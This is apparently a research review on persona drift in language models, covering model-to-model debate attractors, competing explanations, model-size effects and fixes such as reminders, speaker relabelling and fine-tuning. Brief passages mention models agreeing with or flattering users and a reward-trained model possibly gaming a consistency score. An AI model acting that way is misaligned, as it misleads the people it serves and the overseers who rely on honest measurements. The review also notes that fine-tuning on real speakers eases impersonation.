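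The same session text helped when a model had to continue the task that the text came from. Three models chose better arguments for their next command after the real session than after an equally long session on another task. This benefit almost disappeared when the next step belonged to a different kind of task, so Ding and colleagues attribute it to the file names and error messages in the text.

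### Where conversations between models end up

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between different models.

Debates between copies of the same model started out alike and then moved towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors, after the states that a physical system tends to settle into. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 remained combative, and Nemotron combined forceful language with frequent agreement. Each model also reached its own distinct end states when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Anthropic reported an earlier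 and more dramatic case in 2025. In at least 90% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols.

The main statistic for how well these end states separate is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages, measured on embeddings, by the average squared distance of one model's final messages from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as evidence of separation, but the ratio can never be below 1, and two identical models would score about 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in style and the similarity of endings across repeated runs are better evidence.

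To find out how much different models influence each other, they calculated

pull on A = ((m − a) · (b − a)) / ‖b − a‖²

Here a and b are the embeddings of A's and B's final messages after each debated a copy of itself, and m is the embedding of A's final message after debating B. A pull of 0 means A moved no closer to B's usual end state, and 1 means it moved the whole way. On average, the pull was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Chance explains some of this, because a appears in both brackets, so random variation in a single debate makes the pull positive even if the partner has no influence.

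Direct measures of style avoid this problem, and they also show that models are influenced by their opponent in a debate. Models commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating copies of themselves, and flattered more when debating GPT-4o mini. Their opinions were less predictable. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle whichever side they had to argue, while Grok kept a strongly supportive position.

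### Four explanations and their predictions

Drift has four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The model may attend less to the instruction as the conversation grows. Evidence for another persona may accumulate from both the user's messages and the model's own replies, as in the log-odds sum. Post-training may pull the model back to the Assistant. Or the model may be agreeing with the user, a habit that post-training can encourage because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

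| Explanation | Someone restates the persona | The conversation is long but neutral | The model's own replies are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | The persona returns, then fades as more text follows | Drift depends only on length | Helps only by making the context shorter |
| Accumulating evidence | Helps, but less if there is much evidence against the persona | Little drift, because neutral text fits every persona | Helps if the replies were out of character, and harms if they were in character |
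| Pull back to the Assistant | Helps for a while, then the Assistant returns | Drift towards the Assistant | Little change, unless the replies were holding the persona in place |
| Agreement with the user | Little lasting help if the user keeps pressing | No drift, because there is nothing to agree with | Little change while the user's messages remain |

A strong prior for the Assistant doesn't by itself explain why the pull back to the Assistant would grow over time. In Bayes' rule, a prior counts once, at the start, so a strong one makes another persona hard to establish but doesn't make an established persona fade.

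Fading attention to the system prompt could weaken a persona, and the model's prior would then determine what replaces it. Suppose the prior log-odds of a pirate against the Assistant are −4, and the system prompt adds 6. The total is 2, so the pirate has a probability of 88%. If the prompt later loses half its influence, it adds only 3. The total falls to −1 and the pirate's probability to 27%, even though nobody has said anything unlike a pirate.

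### Restating the persona

A reminder could help at first under all four explanations, so the useful evidence is how completely it works and for how long. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) simulated students with ADHD symptoms in conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona description at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35–38% but did not stop it.

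This result is compatible with every explanation, because each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. The judges rated replies in pairs, so even in a pair that followed a reminder, only one reply had the reminder in context. If both had, the result would seem to count against fading attention as the whole explanation, since a fresh copy of the instruction should restore the persona completely.

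Ding and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then showed it a short example of a plainly formatted answer, and left this reminder in the context. For Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score on the programming questions from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the score was still high about 100 messages later. A similar exchange about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score only to between 1.9 and 2.2.

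If attention faded quickly, the reminder should have worn off. However, the reminder practically supplies the answer to a question about a favourite programming language, so that question tests whether the model remembers an instruction more than whether it has resumed a character. The unrelated exchanges partly worked even though they contained nothing about the Assistant's character. They did show it giving brief, impersonal answers, which is evidence about how it talks.

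### Long but neutral conversations

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how fast a prompt's direct influence fades. Xiang ran a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal activations as the text went on. Because the text was the same, any difference must come from the prompts. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, this difference eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt.

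The proof has little bearing on texts of the lengths used in the experiments, so the experimental measurements are more useful. In the trained networks, the difference shrank in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. Each doubling of the text's length therefore left 62–68% of the difference. At this rate, about 80–85% of it would disappear between 100 and 1,600 tokens after the prompt.

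Adding extra attention to the prompt stopped this fading in networks early in training, which is better causal evidence than Li and colleagues' observation that attention and obedience fall together. But the experiments used small models and mostly measured activations. When Xiang tested obedience in conversations, extra attention that grew with the length of the text seemed to help, but no more than a constant amount with the same average strength. This is evidence against the idea that growing dilution weakens instructions in practice, because the growing boost should then have done better.

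A prompt can also have a lasting effect through the text it leads the model to write. Xiang's method deliberately excludes this effect by using the same text after both prompts. In a real conversation, a pirate persona's early replies remain in the context and count as evidence for that persona after the instruction itself has lost influence.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues come closest to testing persona drift in neutral conversations. They assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds, made up of either interview questions to the character or ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The models drifted from their characters in both, but faster with ordinary requests, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens.

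Length alone therefore can't explain the drift. Agreement with the user can't easily explain it either, because someone who asks the vampire for a shortbread recipe doesn't want it to drop the character. The results fit a pull back to the Assistant, but they also fit accumulating evidence about which role the model is in. Requests for recipes and travel plans are typical of what people ask an AI assistant, while the interview questions are typical of what people ask a character.

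Ding and colleagues used a more neutral filler, pages of mock Latin. The average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.165 compared with filler and 0.68 compared with an empty context. If the two comparisons are otherwise alike, long meaningless text alone produces part of the shift. The cause could be the text's length or its oddness.

Real sessions moved the model further than filler did, and shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original. This is roughly what we would expect if each message were a separate piece of evidence about how the Assistant talks. But in that case the drift should also have grown over the session, and it didn't. The main experiments used a window of fixed length, which could have hidden such growth, but a rerun with full histories found none either. Later messages may provide little new evidence, because the thousandth debugging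 message adds little to the first fifty.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports a similar levelling off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. Reminders lowered the level at which the drift settled. The levelling off would fit a balance between the lasting effect of an instruction and the effect of the most recent part of the conversation. It is hard to explain if attention keeps fading or if evidence keeps adding up at a constant rate.

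### Without the model's own replies

No published experiment seems to have removed only the model's replies and then measured an assigned persona. Two studies have done this for ordinary tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model's earlier replies were replaced with one-sentence summaries, its next answer was often as good or better. The paper also describes cases where errors and habits of style carried over from earlier replies. For example, when a user asked for one method of plotting data and then another, the model wrongly kept a setting from its first program in its second.

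In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced all but the last of the model's replies with "Acknowledged". Average performance rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply, so the gain came from removing the replies' content, not from shortening the context.

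We would expect this if personas drift because evidence accumulates over the conversation, but not if they drift because attention fades. But a wrong assumption in a maths answer is different from a lapse of character, and a reply that stays in character should help maintain the persona.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) shows how much such replies can help. The study began with a fault in a personal agent called Paul, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and ran on a customised version of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The software sent Paul's persona description to the model only on the first turn, although the earlier conversation stayed in the context. After some automated status checks, the agent began to talk about Paul as someone else.

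Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in Claude Code. When the description was present on every turn, none of 46 test conversations showed the problem, even after repeated status checks. When it was missing, 37 of 40 did, and one status check was enough to cause it. But when the last exchange before the description disappeared was with a person and rich in Paul's character, the model still spoke as Paul in all 20 cases. The earlier messages in the context had kept the persona going without the description. Putting the description back restored Paul in every conversation where Fraile Navarro tried it.

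The experiment removes the instruction altogether, which is more drastic than letting attention to it fade. Claude Code's own system prompt also remained, so the agent may have called itself Claude because of that prompt rather than its training.

### Which way personas drift

The direction of drift is a further test, because fading attention alone doesn't predict what will replace the persona. In the long dialogues with fictional characters, models' answers became more like the ones they give without a persona. When asked how to hurt someone, Gemma 3 27B, playing a vampire, at first answered in character, but after 102 rounds it refused. Phrases typical of the characters became rarer and phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the ordinary Assistant's had fallen by 41%.

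The pull back to the Assistant explains this well, but it can't explain drift away from the Assistant. Ding and colleagues found that kind of drift in coding sessions, and Lu and colleagues found it along the Assistant Axis in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The two may not be the same kind of drift. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, its activations returned towards the Assistant but its answers to the programming questions did not. Fading attention doesn't explain these cases either, because the default persona comes from training and doesn't depend on an instruction at the start of the context.

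Agreement with the user is a natural explanation for why the debaters softened their positions, but it explains changes in style less well. Claude Haiku's partners had no reason to think that commenting on the conversation would please it, and no one had asked the model in Li and colleagues' experiment to be cheerful when it took on its partner's cheerfulness. These cases fit better with imitation of what is already in the context, which the evidence account predicts.

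Accumulating evidence can explain drift in all these directions, but partly because almost any text can count, after the fact, as evidence for the persona the model ended up with. A fairer test would separate what the user wants from how the user writes. For example, a user who always writes cheerfully could keep asking a gloomy character to stay gloomy. If the model mainly tends to agree with the user, the character should stay gloomy, but if it mainly picks up evidence from the style of the conversation, the character should become more cheerful.

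## Do larger models keep an assigned persona better?

A larger model could infer more from the persona instruction at the start of a chat, but also from every later message that suggests someone else is speaking. Studies that compare model sizes have reached opposite conclusions about which effect is stronger. They test different kinds of consistency, by repeating the same questions, changing the task or extending the conversation, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

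### Repeated questionnaires

In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Each model took them 100 times, with the questions reordered each time. When the prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", larger models gave more consistent and more socially desirable answers. This pattern did not hold when the prompt assigned the persona of a psychiatric patient. With a depression persona, the variation in neuroticism scores fell and then rose again as models grew, and with a schizophrenia persona it jumped at around 32 billion parameters.

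In a much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), the same group (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues) tested about 25 open models with 250 question orders and 100 rewordings of each question. For each question, they measured the standard deviation of a model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. This deviation fell with model size but stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

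A model that answered 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% would have a standard deviation of 0.3. That is little variation for one question, but an average of 0.3 could hide a few questions on which the model's answers vary widely. The researchers conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this figure. They also note that part of the improvement with size may be artificial, because larger models give more extreme answers, and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

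The models in the size comparison always chose their most probable answer, so question order could affect their answers only through the earlier questions and answers in the context. To test this influence, the researchers gave models reworded questions with and without that history. The history made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger ones. Perhaps a small model copies the pattern of recent digits, while a large one treats its earlier answers as a description of itself.

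The four large models were two Llamas and two Qwens. The researchers report p < 0.001 for them, but the test they used can't give a p-value below 0.125 with four data points, so they must have counted individual questions as data points. The result is good evidence about those four models but much weaker evidence about large models in general. The result also depends on the format. In the 2024 study, history made large models' answers less variable when the questions came one at a time, but more variable when they came in batches.

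Reasoning before answering usually made the questionnaire answers less consistent. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that both size and reasoning made answers to reworded questions more consistent in six Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Both studies included Qwen 3 models, so the type of question is a likely reason for the difference. *Same Question, Different Answers* used questions with correct answers, which good reasoning should reach each time. A questionnaire item such as "is sometimes shy, inhibited" has no clear correct answer for a language model, so reasoning can lead to a different rating on each run.

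*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) also used multiple-choice questions, but with assigned personas. It tested five models with 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person, under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words). With the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model, a persona's accuracy differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points between two randomly chosen combinations. The average difference was 1.0 points at 7B and 1.6 at 14B. The 14B model was slightly less stable than the 7B one on two of the paper's three measures, although Guerra-Solano and Li describe larger models as more stable on all three.

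On the remaining measure, stability improved at every step. This measure is the share of questions that a persona did not answer correctly every time, out of those it answered correctly at least once. It fell from 98.6% to 57.7% and then to 52.8%. However, a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only about a 9% chance of answering it correctly in all 48 settings, if its errors are independent. Much of the improvement could therefore come from larger models knowing more answers, whichever persona they are playing.

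### Different tasks and invented characters

Reusens and colleagues compared how well five models expressed a persona in different kinds of work. The table gives the models' entropy scores for traits assigned in the prompt. A lower score means the model was more consistent.

| Model | Happy or sad | Occupation | Personality | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
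| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Across the four kinds of persona, the Llama average improves from 0.39 at 3B to 0.25 at 8B, and only to 0.24 at 70B. The three models come from different releases, so this trend isn't purely due to size. Ministral, the same size as the 8B Llama, averages 0.38, so the choice of developer mattered about as much as the step from 3B to 8B.

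The kind of task also made a large difference. Personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In chats, assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than unassigned ones. So even if larger models are more consistent on questionnaires, they may not be more consistent in conversation.

Role-play benchmarks test how well a model plays a character, which is a different skill from maintaining that character. In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) placed 20 characters, half from existing works and half invented for the test, in group conversations. GPT-4.1 compared each model's next line with one that GPT-4.1 had written itself, and a model earned points only if its line was at least as good. The table shows Qwen 3's scores out of 100.

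| Qwen 3 | English | English, with reasoning | Chinese | Chinese, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13 | 14 | 46 | 52 |
| 32B | 15 | 27 | 63 | 69 |
| 235B | 23 | 32 | 60 | 69 |

Wu and colleagues describe these as clear benefits of scale, but in Chinese the largest model, 235B, did no better than the 32B one. This may be partly because the 235B model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

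Reasoning helped mainly with familiar characters. In English, it raised the 8B model's score for established characters from 13.5 to 17.0 but lowered its score for invented ones from 13.4 to 10.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model rely more on what it already knows about a character and less on the details in the prompt. This resembles the difference between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. The result matters for companies because their chatbot characters are usually invented.

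Reasoning also made all three Qwen 3 models contradict their character's background or the conversation more often, and the error rate didn't fall steadily as model size increased. A model can therefore play a character better while making more mistakes about who the character is, perhaps because livelier replies contain more claims that can be wrong.

### Long conversations

The best evidence that larger models keep assigned personas longer comes from the dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which models played vampires and other fictional characters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (4B and 30B) and Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B). They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger models lost less of their persona between the first and last rounds, and the effect of size held in a regression that controlled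 for model family and character.

Even the largest models drifted significantly, and they too drifted faster when users made ordinary requests. The comparison is unusually fair because every model received the same user messages, but it covers only three pairs. In one pair, the larger model, the 30B Qwen 3, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it does no more computation per token than the smaller one.

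Choi, Hong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024). They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, such as their greatest accomplishment and their relationship with their mother. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, they gave the model 14 questionnaires covering 40 factors, including personality, empathy and attachment. They counted a factor as stable if it showed no statistically significant change. The next table totals their results for the open models, which had no assigned persona. The sizes for Mixtral are the parameters it uses per token.

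| Family and sizes | Smallest model | Next size | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B, 70B and 405B | 23 of 40 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral, 13B and 39B | 27 | 19 | – |
| Qwen 2, 7B and 72B | 20 | 16 | – |

The transcripts suggest a reason for the difference. Small models often declined to discuss a theme, saying they were AIs, or just explained the concept. Larger models joined in and invented memories, regrets and relatives. Choi and colleagues argue that a large model then treats these inventions as facts about itself and changes its questionnaire answers to match. This would be a clear case of a model updating on its own words. It also means the small models were stable partly because they weren't playing a character.

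Some of the change may be appropriate. The themes come from a psychology experiment that used them to bring people closer, and six of the 40 factors describe the model's friendship with its partner. A person who felt closer to someone after 36 intimate questions wouldn't have lost their identity. The partner is also a copy of the same model, so a larger model has to respond to richer and more personal messages. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticise this kind of study for mixing the effect of a long conversation with that of two models talking to each other.

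Choi and colleagues assigned personas only to GPT-4o and Llama 405B. Some characters were outgoing and focused on their goals, and others were emotionally sensitive and easily influenced. GPT-4o had 5 stable factors without a persona, 2 with the outgoing characters and 6 with the sensitive ones. Llama had 7, 16 and 10, respectively. Assigning a persona seems to have helped Llama and made little difference to GPT-4o. No small model received a persona, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are worse at keeping one.

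### Are newer assistants less coherent?

nostalgebraist's impression that assistants are becoming less coherent as characters is best treated as a hypothesis, since the title of the post calls its contents "subjective observations". People now use assistants for a wider range of work, from casual chat to coding sessions that last for hours, so they see more sides of the same character. An assistant that adapts its manner to each of these could seem incoherent to someone who remembers when every reply sounded alike. Recent models also differ greatly from one another, since Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly in the coding-session tests and GPT-6 hardly at all.

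*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows how comparing different generations of models can mislead. It compared the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with newer chat models on emotional support. The reasoning models scored lower on eight of nine qualities, and the researchers first concluded that training for reasoning had made models worse at warm restraint. They then switched reasoning on and off within the same models, in 11 comparisons, and found no effect. They withdrew the claim and now think the gap arose because chat models improved between 2024 and 2026. Claims about size are harder to check because researchers can't switch a model's size on and off.

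### How sharper inference could cut both ways

Larger models do seem to infer more from the same text, as the experiments on Bayesian coherence found. The log-odds sum shows why this alone needn't make a persona last longer. Suppose the persona and the Assistant start out equally probable. The persona instruction adds 6 to the persona's log-odds, and each turn of an unhelpful conversation subtracts 0.3:

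log-odds after t turns = 6 − 0.3t

The total reaches zero after 20 turns, and from then on the Assistant is more probable. If a larger model gives twice as much weight to every piece of evidence, the total becomes 12 − 0.6t, which also reaches zero after 20 turns. The table compares this with two cases in which only one of the weights doubles.

| What the larger model weighs more heavily | Turn at which the persona is lost | Probability of persona at turn 10 | Probability of persona at turn 30 |
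|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| All evidence | 20 | Above 0.99 | Below 0.01 |
| Only the instruction | 40 | Above 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Only the conversation | 10 | 0.50 | Below 0.01 |

If a model weighs all evidence more heavily, it looks steadier in a short test and less steady in a long one, although it loses the persona at the same point. Scale moves that point only if it changes the weights unevenly. In this example, the persona is lost after

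20 × (change in the weight of the instruction) / (change in the weight of the conversation)

turns. A larger model could plausibly change the ratio in either direction. If it recognises that a vampire can share a shortbread recipe, it will give requests for recipes less weight as evidence against the vampire. If it notices faint signs of an ordinary assistant in its own replies, it will give the conversation more.

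The argument also holds when some turns support the persona and others count against it. Doubling every weight doubles the running total but never changes its sign, so the model loses the persona at the same turn.

Two complications slightly favour the larger model. The first is that a prior isn't evidence from the context, so it may not grow with the other weights. Suppose the instruction adds 8 and a prior in favour of the Assistant subtracts 2, leaving 6 as before. Doubling the evidence but not the prior gives 14 − 0.6t, so the persona lasts about 23 turns.

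The model also writes half of the conversation, so its own replies become evidence about the persona. If the persona's probability is the chance that a reply stays in character, the original model will produce about two out-of-character replies in its first 19 turns, and the model that weighs all evidence twice as heavily will produce about one. The second model's context will then contain less evidence against the persona, which should delay the switch. After the switch, its out-of-character replies add to that evidence and make the persona harder to bring back.

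### Does this explain the disagreement?

If larger models gave more weight to all evidence, they should do better in short tests and worse in long ones. The questionnaires answered in the assistant persona fit the prediction for short tests, but the long conversations don't fit the prediction for long ones. Larger models kept their characters better over more than 100 rounds, while the study in which they did worse covered only 36 themes. The fictional characters had faded but not disappeared by the last round, so the prediction could still hold if most of them had not yet reached their turning point. But a turning point beyond 100 rounds would hardly matter to most users.

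The results fit better if the weights that models give to different parts of the context grow unevenly with model size. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave every model a persona instruction, and larger models may have given it more weight relative to the requests that followed. Choi and colleagues' main experiment had no such instruction, so any sharper inference by larger models had to draw on what the models said about themselves and each other. The questionnaire results fit too. The history there was mostly the model's own ratings, and it made large models more stable but small ones less so. If all the weights had grown together, the history should have affected large models in the same direction as small ones, only more strongly.

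Nobody has measured these weights. With two of them free to vary, the argument could have explained almost any result, so the fact that it explains the disagreement is only weak evidence for it so far.

Differences in method could also produce the disagreement, even if the models infer character in the same way. The fictional characters were assigned, while Choi and colleagues mostly followed models that had been given no character. The models also came out at different times. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 were released in 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in 2025, by which time developers may have trained larger models more thoroughly for role play.

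The choice of measure can reverse a result, even for the same conversations. In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the self-ratings of simulated people with ADHD symptoms stayed steady while observers' ratings fell. Choi and colleagues relied on self-ratings, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues relied mostly on a judge.

Counting significant changes may also have made small models look steadier than they were. For example, the agreeableness scores of a larger and a smaller model might both fall by an average of 0.2 points across 20 conversations. The standard deviation of that change might be 0.2 for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one. Dividing the average change by its standard error would then give about 4.5 for the larger model, which is clearly significant, and 1.1 for the smaller one, which is not. Only the larger model would count as having changed, even though both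 drifted equally far on average.

Tosato and colleagues found that small models give noisier answers, so noise that counted as instability in their studies could have counted as stability in Choi and colleagues' experiment. The size of each change would show how much of the gap between 23 and 7 stable factors comes from noise.

By contrast, drift is easy to see when answers vary little between runs, as in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026). Its simulated patients filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate runs, and for 30% of the combinations of question and condition they gave exactly the same score every time. Yet over nine neutral exchanges, the scores rose in four of the five models tested, making the assigned persona more extreme as the patients reported more severe symptoms.

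## What helps an assigned persona hold?

A developer who wants a persona to last can change the evidence in the model's context, the prior that training gives the persona, or the record of what the model has already inferred. In the pirate example, the prior log-odds were −4 and the system prompt added 6. A fresh instruction restores the 6 if it has faded, and training can raise the −4. If changing only one of these helps, that is some evidence about what was going wrong.

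### When to remind the model, and of what

Leins and colleagues tested the timing and content of reminders in their conversations with simulated students with ADHD. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played the students. Every four turns, the same four models rated the student's latest two replies on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Some conversations got a reminder at three fixed points, and others got one whenever the score had moved more than about four points from the first rating.

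The reminder was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. In a third version, a separate monitor model compared the student's current score for each of 18 symptoms with the first rating, then wrote a short instruction about what to change in the next reply.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Cut in the later rate of decline |
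|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column leaves out the drop between the first two ratings, which came before any reminder. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions cut the average loss by 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7.

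Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no reliable advantage over a fixed schedule. It also typically needed four or five general reminders per conversation instead of three. This kind of trigger responds only after the persona has drifted.

The full description worked somewhat better than the two sentences, which had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms. A brief reminder may be enough for a vivid character but not for a subtle one, although the study didn't test this directly.

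Fading attention alone wouldn't explain why the specific instructions worked so much better than a fresh copy of the whole description. Perhaps the model still has the description but fails to apply it. A model instructed to play an easily distracted character still has to infer how that character would respond when a friend asks about group work.

However, the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it partly prepared the model for the test. It also had information that the other reminders lacked. Ratings by people, or on a different scale, would show how much of the 87% is real.

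The method also makes the persona less realistic. To keep the score steady, it has to show much the same symptoms in every pair of replies, which a real student wouldn't do. Because the target is the first rating, a persona that starts as a caricature will stay one, a risk that Leins and colleagues acknowledge.

### Labelling who said what

*SPASM* changes only the labels on the conversation and adds no reminder. It generates dialogues between two models, a client with an assigned persona and a responder. In one dialogue without the new labels, a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning asks for help, then on its next turn asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten turns later it is offering the responder emotional support. Taking over the other speaker's role in this way is called echoing.

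Chat models learn from their training format that "user" marks someone else's words and "assistant" marks their own. If two models talking to each other receive the same transcript with the same labels, those labels are wrong for one of them. SPASM stores each message with its speaker's name, then gives each model a copy of the transcript with that model's messages labeled "self" and the other's labeled "partner". The words and their order stay the same.

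If the responder's advice is mislabeled as the client's, it enters the log-odds sum as evidence that the client is the sort of person who gives advice, when it should be evidence about the responder.

Human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of the sampled conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on which models were talking, and in none of those with the new labels. An automated judge still flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations, so I think echoing was rare in them rather than absent.

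Persona drift fell much less, by between 0.05 and 0.75 standard deviations as measured by the embeddings of the client's answers, and DeepSeek's answers about the client's motivation showed no reliable change. Misattributed evidence therefore seems to explain most of the echoing in these dialogues but only part of the drift. The paper suggests that post-training also pulls the client towards acting as a helpful assistant, and relabelling can't remove that pull.

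Relabelling takes little effort, but it only corrects a fault in how some simulations are set up. An ordinary chat between a person and a chatbot already has the right labels. The experiments on role confusion found that models identify speakers largely by how they sound, so a model may still mix them up even when the labels are right.

### Training the persona in

Activation capping protects only the Assistant, but fine-tuning can make another character the default. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) did this with real people, fine-tuning three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters to produce a given speaker's next remark. They used transcripts of public Zoom recordings from a Washington appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council, with each remark linked to its speaker. In half of the comparisons, the transcripts also had tags for each remark's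 purpose, such as proposing a motion.

The models then simulated whole meetings, and a classifier trained on the real transcripts predicted which speaker each simulated remark was meant to come from. To measure drift, the researchers compared the classifier's accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. The average change, whether up or down, was 0.128 for models given only a detailed prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models.

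Much of that improvement came from the court. Accuracy for the prompted GPT-OSS 120B fell by 45 percentage points over a hearing with tags and by 38 without them. After fine-tuning, it rose by 13 points with tags and fell by 3 without them. Across all models and meetings, fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons. If fine-tuning made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time, so the average is only moderate evidence that it helps. Llama without tags drifted slightly more after fine-tuning.

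The fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, whereas fading attention to a prompt would make them harder to recognise. Merrill and Srivastava think the speakers became more recognisable because the models had trained on remarks that followed plenty of conversation, which is missing at the start of a simulated meeting. The result fits the idea that in-character replies are evidence for the persona, provided that the model produces enough of them early on.

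Changing the prompt showed how much of the persona the model had learned in training. Another set of classifiers judged whether a remark could plausibly have come from its intended speaker. With tags, a fine-tuned model with no system prompt passed 34% of the time, about as often as a model that had not been fine-tuned but had the full prompt (32%). The fine-tuned model passed 64% of the time with the full prompt, and 89% when the researchers removed a numerical summary of the speaker's habits, such as how often they ask questions. A rough description of a persona may therefore make a model less consistent if it has already learned that persona in training.

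A model can also sound like someone without reasoning like them. In the tagged meetings, fine-tuning made all three models less likely to vote in line with what their speaker had argued. Llama's share of consistent votes fell from 93% to 74%. These figures are noisy, but they are a reason not to judge a persona by its style.

Even after fine-tuning, the classifier identified the right speaker for only 20–33% of simulated remarks, compared with about 14% by chance. The method also requires many recorded remarks from each person. And it makes impersonation easier, since people shown a real and a simulated excerpt side by side picked the real one less than half the time.

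Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, researchers scored models on how consistently they kept to their personas over a conversation, then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Leins and colleagues report that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%.

Fine-tuning on one councillor's remarks raises the model's prior for that councillor. Rewarding a model for keeping whatever persona the prompt assigns could change a different part of the inference, by teaching the model to give the instruction more weight relative to the rest of the conversation. The ratio of those weights determines when a persona is lost. If the reward does work this way, the trained model should also keep characters that never appeared in its training. The risk is that the model learns only to score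 well on the measure of consistency. For example, a simulated nurse who mentions her hospital in every reply would look very consistent but be tiresome to talk to.

### Characters that defy expectations

Some personas should be harder to hold because they conflict with what the model would predict. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) call a persona incongruous when it holds a view that is unlikely given the rest of its description. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal out of concern for the stability of the electricity grid.

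Suppose a model gives a climate activist a 95% chance of wanting to phase out coal. The log-odds that the activist opposes the phase-out are then about −2.9. If the prompt says the activist opposes it, and that statement adds 5, the log-odds rise to 2.1, a probability of 89%. If the statement later loses half of its influence, the log-odds fall to −0.4 and the probability to 39%. If the prompt instead says the activist supports the phase-out, the log-odds of support start at +2.9, and the same loss leaves the probability above 99%. So as the prompt's influence fades, the stereotype replaces an unusual character.

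People also often hold views that are unusual for their group. Chu and colleagues used answers from the American Trends Panel, a large US survey, and counted a person as incongruous if their answer differed from the most common one in their group. They found this in 61% of 9,106 cases. A model that always gives the group's most common answer would misrepresent the person in most of these cases.

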